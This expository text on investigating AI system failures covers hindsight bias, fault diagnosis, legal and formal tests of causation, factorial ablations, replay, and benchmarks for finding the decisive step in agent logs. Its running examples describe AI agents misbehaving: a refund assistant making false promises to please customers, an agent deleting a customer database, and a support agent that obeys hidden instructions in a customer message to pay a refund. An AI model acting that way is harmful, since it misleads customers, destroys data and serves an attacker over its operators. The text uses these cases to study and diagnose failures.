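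Some statements in the model's reasoning can be checked directly. If the reasoning cites a rule that allows refunds after 60 days, the investigator can look for that rule in the document the model retrieved. Finding it would show that the promise had a basis in that document, but the investigator would have to replay the conversation with the correct policy to learn whether the model would then have refused the refund. An explanation requested after the event is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it as a new answer and may have no access to whatever produced the old one.

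The saved reasoning may also be incomplete, as it was after the Claude Code update that hid reasoning from transcripts.

### Hindsight

Unlike the people involved, investigators already know the outcome. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Richard Cook warns in *How Complex Systems Fail* that knowing the outcome makes earlier events seem as if they should have stood out at the time.

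For example, some of OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update of April 2025 seemed slightly off. To judge whether this was a clear warning or only sounds like one because the launch went wrong, an investigator would need to know how often testers said the same about updates that caused no trouble. If they said it about nine in ten of those updates, the remark carried little information.

One precaution is to record on the timeline what each person could see at each point, separately from what the investigation found later. Another is to check what staff did on ordinary days. If the shop's staff had often switched off the review step during busy periods and nothing had gone wrong, the decision to do so again was still a contributing cause, but it was routine and probably did not feel risky.

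### Listing the candidates

The first candidates are the seven places where an AI system can fail, from the training objective to the way people use it. Ezell and colleagues add a more detailed list of errors in the agent's own behaviour, which they call cognitive errors and divide into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The refund assistant might have overlooked the date on the policy, misunderstood its terms, chosen to please the customer, or entered the wrong order number. The categories describe visible flaws in behaviour, whether or not the system thinks as a person does. These errors are close to the outcome and have causes of their own. If the assistant misunderstood the policy, for example, the policy may have been badly written or the model may not have been good enough.

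Engineers often arrange candidate causes in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the outcome and works backwards. Each branching point shows whether all the conditions below it are necessary or any one is enough, so the diagram can represent both joint causes and causes that are each sufficient. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by Mylius (2024), who applied fault trees to AI safety incidents and used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. This produces a longer list with little effort, but causes inferred from the report alone are only what might have happened, and someone still has to check each one against the logs. Sidhu and colleagues consider incident analysis in AI safety to be at an early stage.

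A fault can be present without having contributed to the outcome. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* distinguishes the chance that a patient has a disease from the chance that the disease is causing the symptoms. A disease that could not have caused any of the symptoms cannot be the diagnosis, however likely the patient is to have it. Likewise, even if the shop's warranty page is years out of date, it did not cause the refund promise if the assistant never opened it and was never trained on it. The list therefore needs two columns, one for evidence that each fault was present and one for how it could have led to this outcome.

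### Diagnosis when several parts may have failed

Seven candidates can form 127 combinations of one or more, which is too many to investigate separately. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) shows how to shorten such a list using logic. The method starts with a description of how a system behaves when all its components work. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one component has failed.

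A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A hitting set contains at least one component from every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any component would leave it with none from some conflict set. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of faulty components that makes the description consistent with the observations, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

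The refund case can be worked through with three components: the policy document, the model and the review step. Assume that a sound model with a correct policy never makes a false promise, and that a working review stops every false promise. A false promise has reached a customer. This gives two minimal conflict sets:

- {policy, model}, because if both were sound, the assistant would not have written the promise;
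- {review}, because if the review were working, the promise would not have got through.

Every hitting set must include the review and at least one of the policy and the model. The diagnoses are therefore {policy, review} and {model, review}. On these assumptions, no single faulty component can explain the outcome, and an investigator can know this before reading any logs.

Suppose the investigator then reads the policy and finds it out of date. The only remaining diagnosis is {policy, review}, but the model could still be faulty too. Under Reiter's principle of parsimony, a diagnosis includes no more faults than the observations require. Training on ratings might have made the model far too ready to make promises, but the diagnosis would omit the model because the old policy already explains the promise.

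A diagnosis with a single fault, if there is one, is a sound starting point because components normally fail independently. If each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, two particular components will both be faulty in only 1 in 10,000 cases. Further evidence can still overturn a single-fault diagnosis, as an example from de Kleer and Williams shows.

The example circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1% chance of having failed. Both outputs should be 12, but the first is 10. The second is correct. After one measurement inside the circuit, the most likely diagnosis, with a probability of 94.2%, is that only the first adder has failed. The next measurement finds that a multiplier feeding both adders has produced 4 instead of 6. That explains the first output, but it should have made the second output wrong too. A final measurement shows that the second adder is also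 faulty. It added 2 too many, which cancelled the multiplier's error. The probability that exactly these two parts have failed is 97.0%, so the first adder is probably fine.

De Kleer and Williams describe this as an unusual fault, so the example doesn't establish that such reversals are common. The 94.2% was also calculated correctly from the evidence available at that point. The example shows that eliminating possible causes until one is left can fail when there may be several faults. Reiter proves that this procedure is safe for choosing among single faults, provided each of the current diagnoses predicts a definite result for the measurement. Even then, the measurement can introduce larger combinations of faults. In one of his examples, a single measurement rules out all four existing diagnoses and replaces them with four larger ones.

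AI systems fit the theory only loosely. The theory requires a description of correct behaviour and a fixed list of components. De Kleer and Williams also exclude faults that come and go, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Some failures involve no broken component, as with the word limits in Claude Code, which worked as designed. Still, it is useful to ask which combinations of causes would account for every observation, even where nobody can calculate the answer.

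### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Doctors have two competing maxims for this problem. Occam's razor, as they use it, is to seek one diagnosis that explains all the symptoms. Hickam's dictum is that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". In *Hickam's Dictum*, Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024) formally analyzed multiple diagnoses, an analysis they say had been missing.

Their results mostly support Occam's razor. The medical news site MDedge reports that they analysed 220 published case records and problem-solving reports from 2017 to 2023 and found that every final diagnosis was a unifying one. They also reviewed case reports of multiple diagnoses. According to Newswise, in most of these one disease had caused the other, the second disease was already present, or the second had no symptoms and was found by chance. Cases of several independent diseases, all causing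 symptoms, were rare.

Patients do sometimes have several conditions at once. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient whose vomiting of blood, chest pain and difficulty breathing looked like a ruptured oesophagus, but who had a collapsed lung, acute pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper gut. Published cases may also overstate how often one diagnosis is enough, because a puzzle with a single answer makes a better teaching case.

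Patients with several diseases can be difficult for diagnostic software too. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis* tested the diagnostic software Ada DX on 93 cases, and the software's top suggestion was wrong in ten. Seven of those ten patients had more than one disease. The software found some of the diseases in three of the seven and was entirely wrong in the other four. These counts don't give an error rate for patients with several diseases, because they leave out those the software diagnosed correctly.

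Hickam's dictum deserves more weight with AI systems than with patients, for two reasons. First, complaints about an AI product come from many people using different models and settings, so they are less likely to share a single cause than one patient's symptoms are. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had three separate bugs, and the complaints about them were mixed together. Second, AI products usually have safeguards, so when a failure reaches users, a safeguard has often failed too.

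### When to keep looking after finding one fault

The chance of a second fault depends on how often the first causes the failure by itself. Suppose faults A and B are independent, each is present in 10% of systems, and the failure never happens without at least one of them. Among 1,000 systems, 10 will have both faults, 90 only A, 90 only B, and 810 neither.

Suppose first that either fault always causes the failure. Then 190 systems fail, and 100 of those have B, so a failed system has about a 53% chance of having B before anyone inspects it. Now suppose an engineer finds A in it. Of the 100 failed systems with A, 10 also have B, so the chance of B falls back to 10%, the same as before the failure. Because A fully explains the failure, the failure is no longer evidence for B.

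Now suppose that either fault alone causes the failure only 10% of the time, while both together cause it 90% of the time. Then 9 of the 90 systems with only A fail, as do 9 of the 10 with both. Half of these 18 failed systems have B, so when an engineer finds A in a failed system, the chance that B is also present is 50%. This is five times its original level, even though the faults are independent and the engineer has already found a real one.

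The general rule uses odds:

odds of B after finding A = original odds of B × (failure rate with both faults ÷ failure rate with A alone)

The original odds are 1 to 9. In the first case the ratio is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. In the second it is 90% ÷ 10% = 9, which makes them even. Investigators will rarely know these rates precisely, but they can often tell whether the fault they have found usually causes the failure on its own. If the old refund policy had been in place for six months and the assistant had correctly refused hundreds of similar requests, the policy alone would be a poor explanation for this promise, and investigators should keep looking for other causes.

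The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. If they share a cause, finding one makes the other more likely. A shop that forgot to update its refund policy may have forgotten its delivery terms for the same reason. If half of all systems with A also had B, the chance of B would be 50% even if A always caused the failure. Even a 10% chance may justify another hour's work if the next failure would be expensive.

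### Stopping at the first plausible cause

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis too early and dismissing later evidence. It often goes with anchoring, which means keeping a first impression despite contrary facts. This mistake can lead doctors to name too many causes as well as too few. *Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis* describes a case in which doctors attributed shadows in a patient's lungs to fluid from heart failure and treated fever, cough and breathlessness as pneumonia, when one rare cancer could explain all of it.

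*Subacute Combined Degeneration Masking Spinal Stenosis* describes a patient whose doctors knew he had a vitamin B12 deficiency and at first attributed his weakness and poor coordination to the nerve damage it had caused. Meanwhile, a narrowing of the spine in his neck had been getting worse.

In the cancer case, the shadows grew worse after treatment for excess fluid, which should have raised doubts about heart failure as the explanation. The report on the spinal patient advises doctors to question a diagnosis when treatment does not bring the expected improvement. An investigator of an AI failure can notice such a warning more easily by writing down, before any repair, what they expect to see if the suspected cause is correct. If the old policy fully explains the assistant's behaviour, replacing it should end the false refund promises at once, and the assistant should not be making false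 promises about delivery dates or warranties.

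## Testing each cause by changing it

If you replace the old refund policy and check whether the false promises stop, you are running a but-for test on a live system. Lawyers apply the same test hypothetically when they ask whether a loss would have happened without the defendant's act.

The test works well for joint causes but fails for overdetermination and pre-emption. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have spent decades repairing it, and their repairs help investigators by specifying what to change and what to hold constant.

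### Where the but-for test fails

If the assistant's policy document and help page are both out of date, and either alone would have led to the promise, neither counts as a cause under this test. The agent that deleted the customer database at two o'clock doesn't count as a cause either, because the faulty script would have deleted it at three.

Narrowing the outcome to the loss at two o'clock corrects the answer about the agent, but the narrower the description, the more things count as causes. If the outcome is the exact wording of a promise, a customer's typing error may be one of its causes. Narrowing also doesn't correct the answer about the two stale pages, unless they would have led to different promises. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) calls the but-for account "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, but notes that many legal texts still officially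 endorse it.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the best-known replacement in 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts, he was building on H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who had developed a largely identical test. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the test has three steps:

1. List the conditions that were actually present.
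2. Find a set of them that was sufficient for the outcome.
3. Remove the condition in question from that set. If the remainder is no longer sufficient, the condition was a cause.

For the two stale pages, one sufficient set contains the customer's question and the old policy document. The question alone would not have produced the promise, so the document was a cause. The help page doesn't affect this test because it is not in the set. Replacing the document with the help page gives a second sufficient set, which shows that the help page was a cause too.

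Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, described Wright's work as the most successful and influential in its area in recent years. Wright (2023) reports in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* that courts increasingly use the test, including the highest courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, though he is describing the success of his own idea.

The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a case of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, while the drinking alone does not, so the test seems to make Claire a cause of the death. Wright answers that the poison would have been a cause only if Pamela had been alive when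 it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoned tea guarantees her death either way, so adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since Pamela must also not be immune to the poison and nobody must give her an antidote.

In his defence, Wright distinguishes ordinary sufficiency from what he calls causal sufficiency. Conditions are sufficient in the ordinary sense if the outcome follows from them. To be causally sufficient, they must complete the "if" part of a causal law, and the outcome must come about through that law. In the database case, the script's place on the schedule guarantees that the data will be gone after three o'clock, but the script can delete only data that still exist, and by three there were none. This distinction seems right for software, where a log often shows which process ran to completion,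 but to apply it the investigator must already know a good deal about the mechanism.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with the ambiguity by requiring an explicit model. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. The model lists the variables that matter and gives an equation for each one that depends on others. For the deleted database, it could be this:

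| Variable | Rule | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent issues the delete command | Set by outside circumstances | Yes |
| Script is on the schedule | Set by outside circumstances | Yes |
| Agent deletes the data | Yes if the agent issues the command | Yes |
| Script deletes the data | Yes if it is on the schedule and the agent has not deleted the data | No |
| Data are lost | Yes if the agent or the script deletes them | Yes |

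Under the 2015 version, a condition (or a combination of conditions) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three requirements:

- AC1: The condition and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these keep their actual values, changing the condition prevents the outcome.
- AC3: The condition contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing is not a cause of a fire if dropping the match would meet the other requirements alone.

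To test the agent, we keep "script deletes the data" at its actual value, "no", and suppose the agent never issued the command. Then neither the agent nor the script deletes the data, so the agent's command was a cause. To test the script, we suppose it was not on the schedule. The agent still deletes the data at two o'clock, whichever other variables we keep at their actual values, so the script was not a cause.

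Testing the agent means supposing that the script runs, finds the data and fails to delete them. Nobody believes this would have happened, but supposing it removes the backup cause from the comparison, so the effect of the completed path becomes visible.

The versions of the definition give different answers about the two stale pages. The 2001 and 2005 versions let an investigator suppose that other variables had values they did not actually have, though a further condition prevents this from making the script a cause. The investigator can therefore suppose that the help page was correct, find that the promise then depends on the document, and call the document a cause. The 2015 version does not allow that supposition. With the help page as it actually was, changing the document makes no difference, so only the pair is a cause and each page is "part of a cause". Halpern sees merit in both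 answers. The older versions fit the way people talk, while the newer one distinguishes two faults that were each enough from two that were both needed. The newer answer is also more practical for repair, because the pair it identifies as the cause is exactly what the shop has to correct.

Every version still requires judgement about the model. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one company discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the first company could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second company's discharge was not a cause under the older versions. If the first could have discharged any amount, the second company's discharge was a cause, because it would have been decisive had the first discharged only 4. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better describes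 the world. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition.

### Degree of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number between 0 and 1, using the older form of the definition:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

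Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause passes the but-for test. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, changing one vote makes no difference. Five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5, and every voter has responsibility 1/6.

The document is not decisive while the help page is also stale. Correcting the help page, which is one change, would make the document decisive, so k = 1 and the document's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the help page's responsibility is also 1/2. If a third page had the same old rule, each page's responsibility would be 1/3.

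The two halves add up to 1, but they are not shares of the outcome, which would take a different method to calculate. If the promise had required both an old policy and a missing review, changing either one alone would have prevented it. Each would then have had k = 0 and responsibility 1, for a total of 2.

The measure counts changes regardless of their size or likelihood, so correcting a web page and retraining a model each count as one. Neglect can also lower the measured responsibility of each fault, because a stale document with nine equally stale copies has a responsibility of only 1/10. But if the shop's software generates the nine copies from the document, correcting the document corrects them all, and the document's responsibility is 1. An investigator who reports such a number should therefore say which faults could have varied independently of one another.

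Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Rollback and ablation

Nobody can write down the equations for a language model as they can for a deleted database, so investigators have to change the real system to find out what depends on what. The quickest change is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version. It can protect users before anyone understands the fault. But a release often contains many changes and a rollback removes them all, so recovery points to the release without showing which change was responsible. Customers may also be asking different questions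 after the rollback. Running both versions at once and randomly assigning conversations to them avoids this second problem.

An ablation removes one part and keeps the others, as Anthropic's engineers did when they took lines out of Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. Replacing the shop's policy document takes minutes, but removing the effect of the thumbs-up ratings means training a second model without them. Two training runs can turn out differently by chance, so an investigator who compares just one model trained with the ratings and one trained without them could mistake a chance difference for the effect of the ratings, however many conversations they run.

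Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) point out in *SETA* that testing the whole system detects a failure but doesn't show which component caused it, while testing components alone misses faults that arise from their interaction. Their method changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks each component's output while the full system runs. They applied it to a railway inspection system made up of several neural networks. The shop could reword a customer's question and check that the assistant still retrieves the same policy. This finds an inconsistent search without anyone writing the correct reply in advance.

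### Testing the faults in combination

Changing one thing at a time also cannot separate what a component does alone from what it does only in combination with another, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes. A factorial design tests the combinations. Three faults, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

The following figures for the refund assistant are invented. They give the number of wrong promises that reach customers per 1,000 conversations. P stands for the thumbs-up training, R for the out-of-date policy and C for the missing check.

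| | Check working | Check missing (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither P nor R | 2 | 2 |
| P: thumbs-up training | 5 | 26 |
| R: out-of-date policy | 14 | 22 |
| P and R | 20 | 62 |

Suppose an engineer adds each fault on its own to the fault-free system. The thumbs-up training adds 3 wrong promises, the old policy adds 12 and the missing check adds none. All three faults together add 60, but from the separate tests the engineer might expect only 15 and conclude that the check is useless.

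Another engineer starts from the failing system and repairs each fault alone. Restoring the check prevents 42 wrong promises, removing the thumbs-up training prevents 40, and correcting the policy prevents 36. The total is 118, nearly twice the 60 that the faults added. Both engineers measured correctly, but each tested only four of the eight combinations.

The check has no effect on the sound system because it has almost nothing to catch there. (The remaining 2 wrong promises are evidently of a kind that it misses.) Once the assistant has had the thumbs-up training, the check is the difference between 5 wrong promises and 26. With the policy correct, the interaction between P and C is the rate with both, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither:

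26 − 5 − 2 + 2 = 21 per 1,000.

The same calculation gives an interaction of 8 between the old policy and the missing check, and 3 between the old policy and the training. Adding the separate effects and the three pairwise interactions to the original 2 gives a prediction of 49 wrong promises when all three faults are present. The table shows 62, so another 13 occur only when all three are present.

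Researchers have begun to use this design on AI agents. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three tools given to an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. The simulator study had four components and therefore 16 combinations. It tested eight of them, chosen so that the average effect of one component would not be mixed up with interactions between pairs of components, and added three further configurations.

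Halving the design in this way is riskier with three faults. If the shop tested only each fault alone and all three together, it would estimate the average effect of the thumbs-up training as

(5 + 62) ÷ 2 − (14 + 2) ÷ 2 = 25.5 per 1,000.

Testing the other four combinations would give 11, and testing all eight gives 18.25. The two four-combination tests give different results because each mixes the effect of the training with the interaction between the old policy and the missing check.

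### How many runs it takes

The table gives true rates, which a real shop would have to estimate from samples. A common approximation for the number of conversations needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

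Restoring the check lowers the rate of wrong promises from 62 per 1,000 conversations to 20. To detect that difference, the shop needs about 350 conversations in each group, and it would expect about 22 wrong promises in one and 7 in the other. The rate is 22 per 1,000 for the old policy with a missing check and 20 for the old policy with thumbs-up training. Finding out which of these pairs is worse would take about 80,000 conversations in each group and hardly affect what the shop should do.

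Interactions take more conversations to measure because each estimate combines four uncertain rates. Measuring the interaction of 21 between the training and the missing check takes about 600 conversations in each of four groups. Measuring the interaction of 3 between the training and the old policy takes about 35,000 in each.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows that a single set of runs can mislead. It tests all 32 combinations of five agent components on a set of questions. With one random seed, tool use alone scored highest, at 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds, the average for tool use alone fell to 0.233, and at least four larger combinations were statistically indistinguishable from it. The full set of components still did worse, at 0.177, and scored lower than tool use alone in eight of the ten repetitions. This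 is good evidence that adding every component hurt performance, but the original ranking was partly luck.

### From a rate to one promise

Even exact rates do not show whether the thumbs-up training caused one particular customer's promise. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, express this question as the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. This is a but-for test with a probability attached, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination and would give each of the two stale pages a probability of zero.

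Let p₁ be the rate of wrong promises with the fault and p₀ the rate without it. If the comparison is fair, the probability of necessity is at least (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁. With the other two faults present, the refund table gives:

- P, the thumbs-up training: (62 − 22) ÷ 62 = 0.65
- R, the out-of-date policy: (62 − 26) ÷ 62 = 0.58
- C, the missing check: (62 − 20) ÷ 62 = 0.68

The upper bound is the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁. Here it is 1 for all three, so based on the rates alone, the value for the thumbs-up training could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.

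If the same 1,000 conversations happened twice, once with the thumbs-up training and once without, 62 would contain a wrong promise with the training and 22 without it. If the training never prevents a wrong promise, the 22 conversations that go wrong without it also go wrong with it. The training is then responsible for the other 40 of the 62, a share of 0.65. But the training might also prevent some wrong promises, perhaps because customers reward replies that quote the order date, which makes the assistant look it up. In the extreme case, none of the 22 are among the 62, and all 62 depend on the training. The rates are the same in both cases, so collecting more of the same data would not distinguish between them.

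The lower bound is exact under two assumptions. The first is exogeneity, or no confounding, meaning that nothing else makes the conversations with the fault more or less likely to go wrong. Random assignment ensures this. Without exogeneity, even the lower bound can be wrong. If staff switch off the check on busy days, and busy days bring more refund requests, the comparison overstates the effect of the missing check by including some of the effect of the extra requests. The second assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the fault never prevents the outcome. This is plausible for the missing check, since a check that only blocks replies cannot create a wrong promise. It is less plausible for the training, which may have changed the assistant's behaviour in many ways.

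Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as the criterion for legal responsibility. When p₁ is more than twice p₀, the lower bound is above one half, so the cause is more likely than not to have been necessary. They call this practice conservative, because the true probability can exceed one half even when the risk has not doubled. All three faults in the refund case meet the criterion, with ratios of 2.8 for the training, 2.4 for the policy and 3.1 for the check. This is possible because several conditions can each be necessary for the same promise.

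A fault can be necessary for many failures but rarely sufficient to cause one. Under the same two assumptions, adding the thumbs-up training to an assistant that already had the other faults would spoil only 40 of the 978 conversations that would otherwise have gone well, about 4%. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025), a later paper, derives bounds for variables with more than two values, such as an effort setting that can be low, medium or high.

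### Replaying the event

The figure of 0.65 applies to this customer only if their conversation was typical of those that went wrong. Replaying the actual conversation gives more specific evidence. Suppose the shop replays it enough times to make chance unimportant, and the assistant makes the promise in 80% of runs with all three faults and in 76% of runs using a model without the thumbs-up training. The probability of necessity is then between (80 − 76) ÷ 80 = 0.05 and (100 − 76) ÷ 80 = 0.30. The training probably made no difference to this customer, even though it was necessary for most of the wrong promises overall.

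A replay needs a control, because some failures disappear when the agent simply tries again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes one. It tests an agent in a simulated back office for an online shop, on tasks such as working out compensation when the files contain both a current policy and an outdated one. The software restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the same agent continue five times. For the control, it does the same with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five runs after the new action and one of the five after the original, the credit for the change is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

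They first replayed 143 runs without changing anything and kept the 103 whose outcomes were stable. The method therefore suits systematic failures better than erratic ones. They also caution that an action that rescues a run may not correct the earliest cause of the failure. For example, an agent that searched badly at step 5 might still succeed if it is given the right document at step 30.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a step with the same model instead of replacing the step with a better one. In its example, a support agent reads a customer message with hidden instructions to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a confirmation. Rerunning any step also reruns everything after it. If the agent decides to pay only half the time, rerunning from the harmless order lookup will avoid the refund in half the runs, and the lookup will seem responsible.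 The method therefore selects the latest step at which rerunning still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Here that is the decision, because once the agent has decided to pay, it always does.

This rule also has a weakness, because the step it selects can depend on the size of the test. If the agent occasionally changes its mind just before paying, a small test will miss that and the rule will select the decision, while a larger test may detect it and lead the rule to select the payment. Shah has checked the method only on artificial models with known answers. He also shows that when a failure needs two bad steps, testing each separately gives both full responsibility, as with the engineer whose three repairs added up to 118.

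### What replay cannot restore

A replay may not reproduce even the model's words. Setting the randomness to zero makes a model choose the most probable token every time, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests the chip is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and every later token may then differ.

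*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the output of a fixed prompt run alone with its output in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same output as the solitary run, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the text diverged at token 58. This shows that batching can change the output, but a test of one prompt can't show how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that outputs also vary with the type and number of chips. They were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers, but much less stable with a common 16-bit format. An investigator who runs a model locally can control these conditions. A customer of a commercial service usually can't, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It is therefore more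 practical to compare how often the promise appears over many replays than to expect one replay to match the record.

The responses of the people in the conversation are harder to reproduce. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of a model's replies, then replays the user's later messages unchanged. If the refund assistant had refused in its second reply, the customer might have argued, given up or asked for a manager. But the recording contains only what the customer wrote after being told the money was on its way.

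Investigators also can't always restore the outside world. A website may have changed since the incident, and repeating a payment would send real money. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and do not cover real side effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns coding and arithmetic tasks, but for web browsing it has a language model predict how the altered run would have ended. That prediction can be wrong, like any other model output.

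In the refund case, the missing check poses a similar problem if a person was supposed to do it. Nobody reviewed the promise, so there is no decision to replay. The shop can show the promise to a reviewer now, but a reviewer who knows that it led to a dispute will probably reject it. The test would be fairer if the shop mixed the promise in with ordinary replies on a busy afternoon and gave the reviewer the policy document that staff were using at the time.

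## Finding the decisive step in the logs of AI agents

Replaying a failed run is slow, so an investigator first needs to know which steps are worth replaying. Since 2025, researchers have tried to identify those steps from the log alone, usually by giving the log to a language model. Most of them study systems in which several agents take turns on one job. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where that agent went wrong.

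Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with a team of agents. At step 1 a coordinator passes on the customer's question. At step 2 a search agent fetches the old refund policy, although the current one is also on file, and at step 3 it fetches the help page. Another agent decides at step 4 that a refund is due, and a writing agent makes the promise at step 5. At step 6 a checking agent approves it without opening the current policy.

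### What makes a step decisive

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and recent methods such as *DeFA* (2026) still use it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, keep everything before it, put the correct action in its place and let the run continue. The mistake is decisive if Z changes from 1 to 0. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

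decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

This is a but-for test on single actions, with ties going to the earliest. In the refund team, fetching the current policy at step 2 would have prevented the promise, and so would a proper check at step 6. Both steps are decisive, so the tie goes to step 2. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and the shop may still find the checker easier to repair.

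Suppose the search agent also fetches an out-of-date help page, and either page alone would have led to the promise. Correcting one search leaves the other bad page in place, so neither search passes the test. The agents at steps 4 and 5 acted properly on what they received. The only decisive step is now the check at step 6, so the second bad search moves the blame from the search agent to the checker. If the team had no checker, the run would have no decisive step, because only correcting both searches would prevent the failure.

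The answer also depends on what "let the run continue" means. In the original wording, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes every later mistake too, so correcting the first mistake, however trivial, always rescues the run, and step 2 is decisive again. But if the agents carry on from the corrected step, they can still make the second bad search, and then step 2 is not decisive.

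*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction prevents, choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps when failure comes in degrees, but if the refund team had no checker, correcting either search alone would not reduce the failure at all. The method scores a step by how much correcting it improves the predicted outcome once all earlier steps have been corrected. With two stale pages, step 2 would get no credit and step 3 would get all of it, provided the predictions were right. The same log can therefore yield step 2, 3 or 6 as the decisive step, depending on details that a reader of the final report would probably never see.

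### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and their colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It has 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by a program, with at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that browses the web and reads files, with up to 130 steps each. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and settled those by discussion.

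The experts judged the logs by reading them, without rerunning anything. Their instructions were to choose one agent, even if none had made an obvious mistake, and to prefer the one that had made the most serious mistake. The most serious mistake may not be the earliest decisive one, so the labels don't quite match the definition.

The researchers then tested three ways of asking GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. The figures below average their results over both kinds of team, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt.

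| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read step by step, stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half containing the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o was clearly useful for naming the agent. Its best score for naming the step was less than three points above guessing, and all three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs. Using a newer model was not enough to fix this. When Wang and colleagues gave whole Magentic-One logs to two newer models, GPT-5 found the labelled step 3.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it 5.2% of the time.

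### Labels from replay and injected faults

Expert labels are expensive, and the Who&When experts had not tested whether correcting the labelled step would save the run. In *AgenTracer*, a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced labels by experiment. They gave a language model a failed log, any error messages and the correct answer. Working forward from the first step, the model proposed a small correction to each step that was not supposed to give away the solution, and the system reran the rest. The team labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive one.

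They also used fault injection, starting from a successful run, corrupting one randomly chosen step and continuing from there. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was the decisive one by construction. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems.

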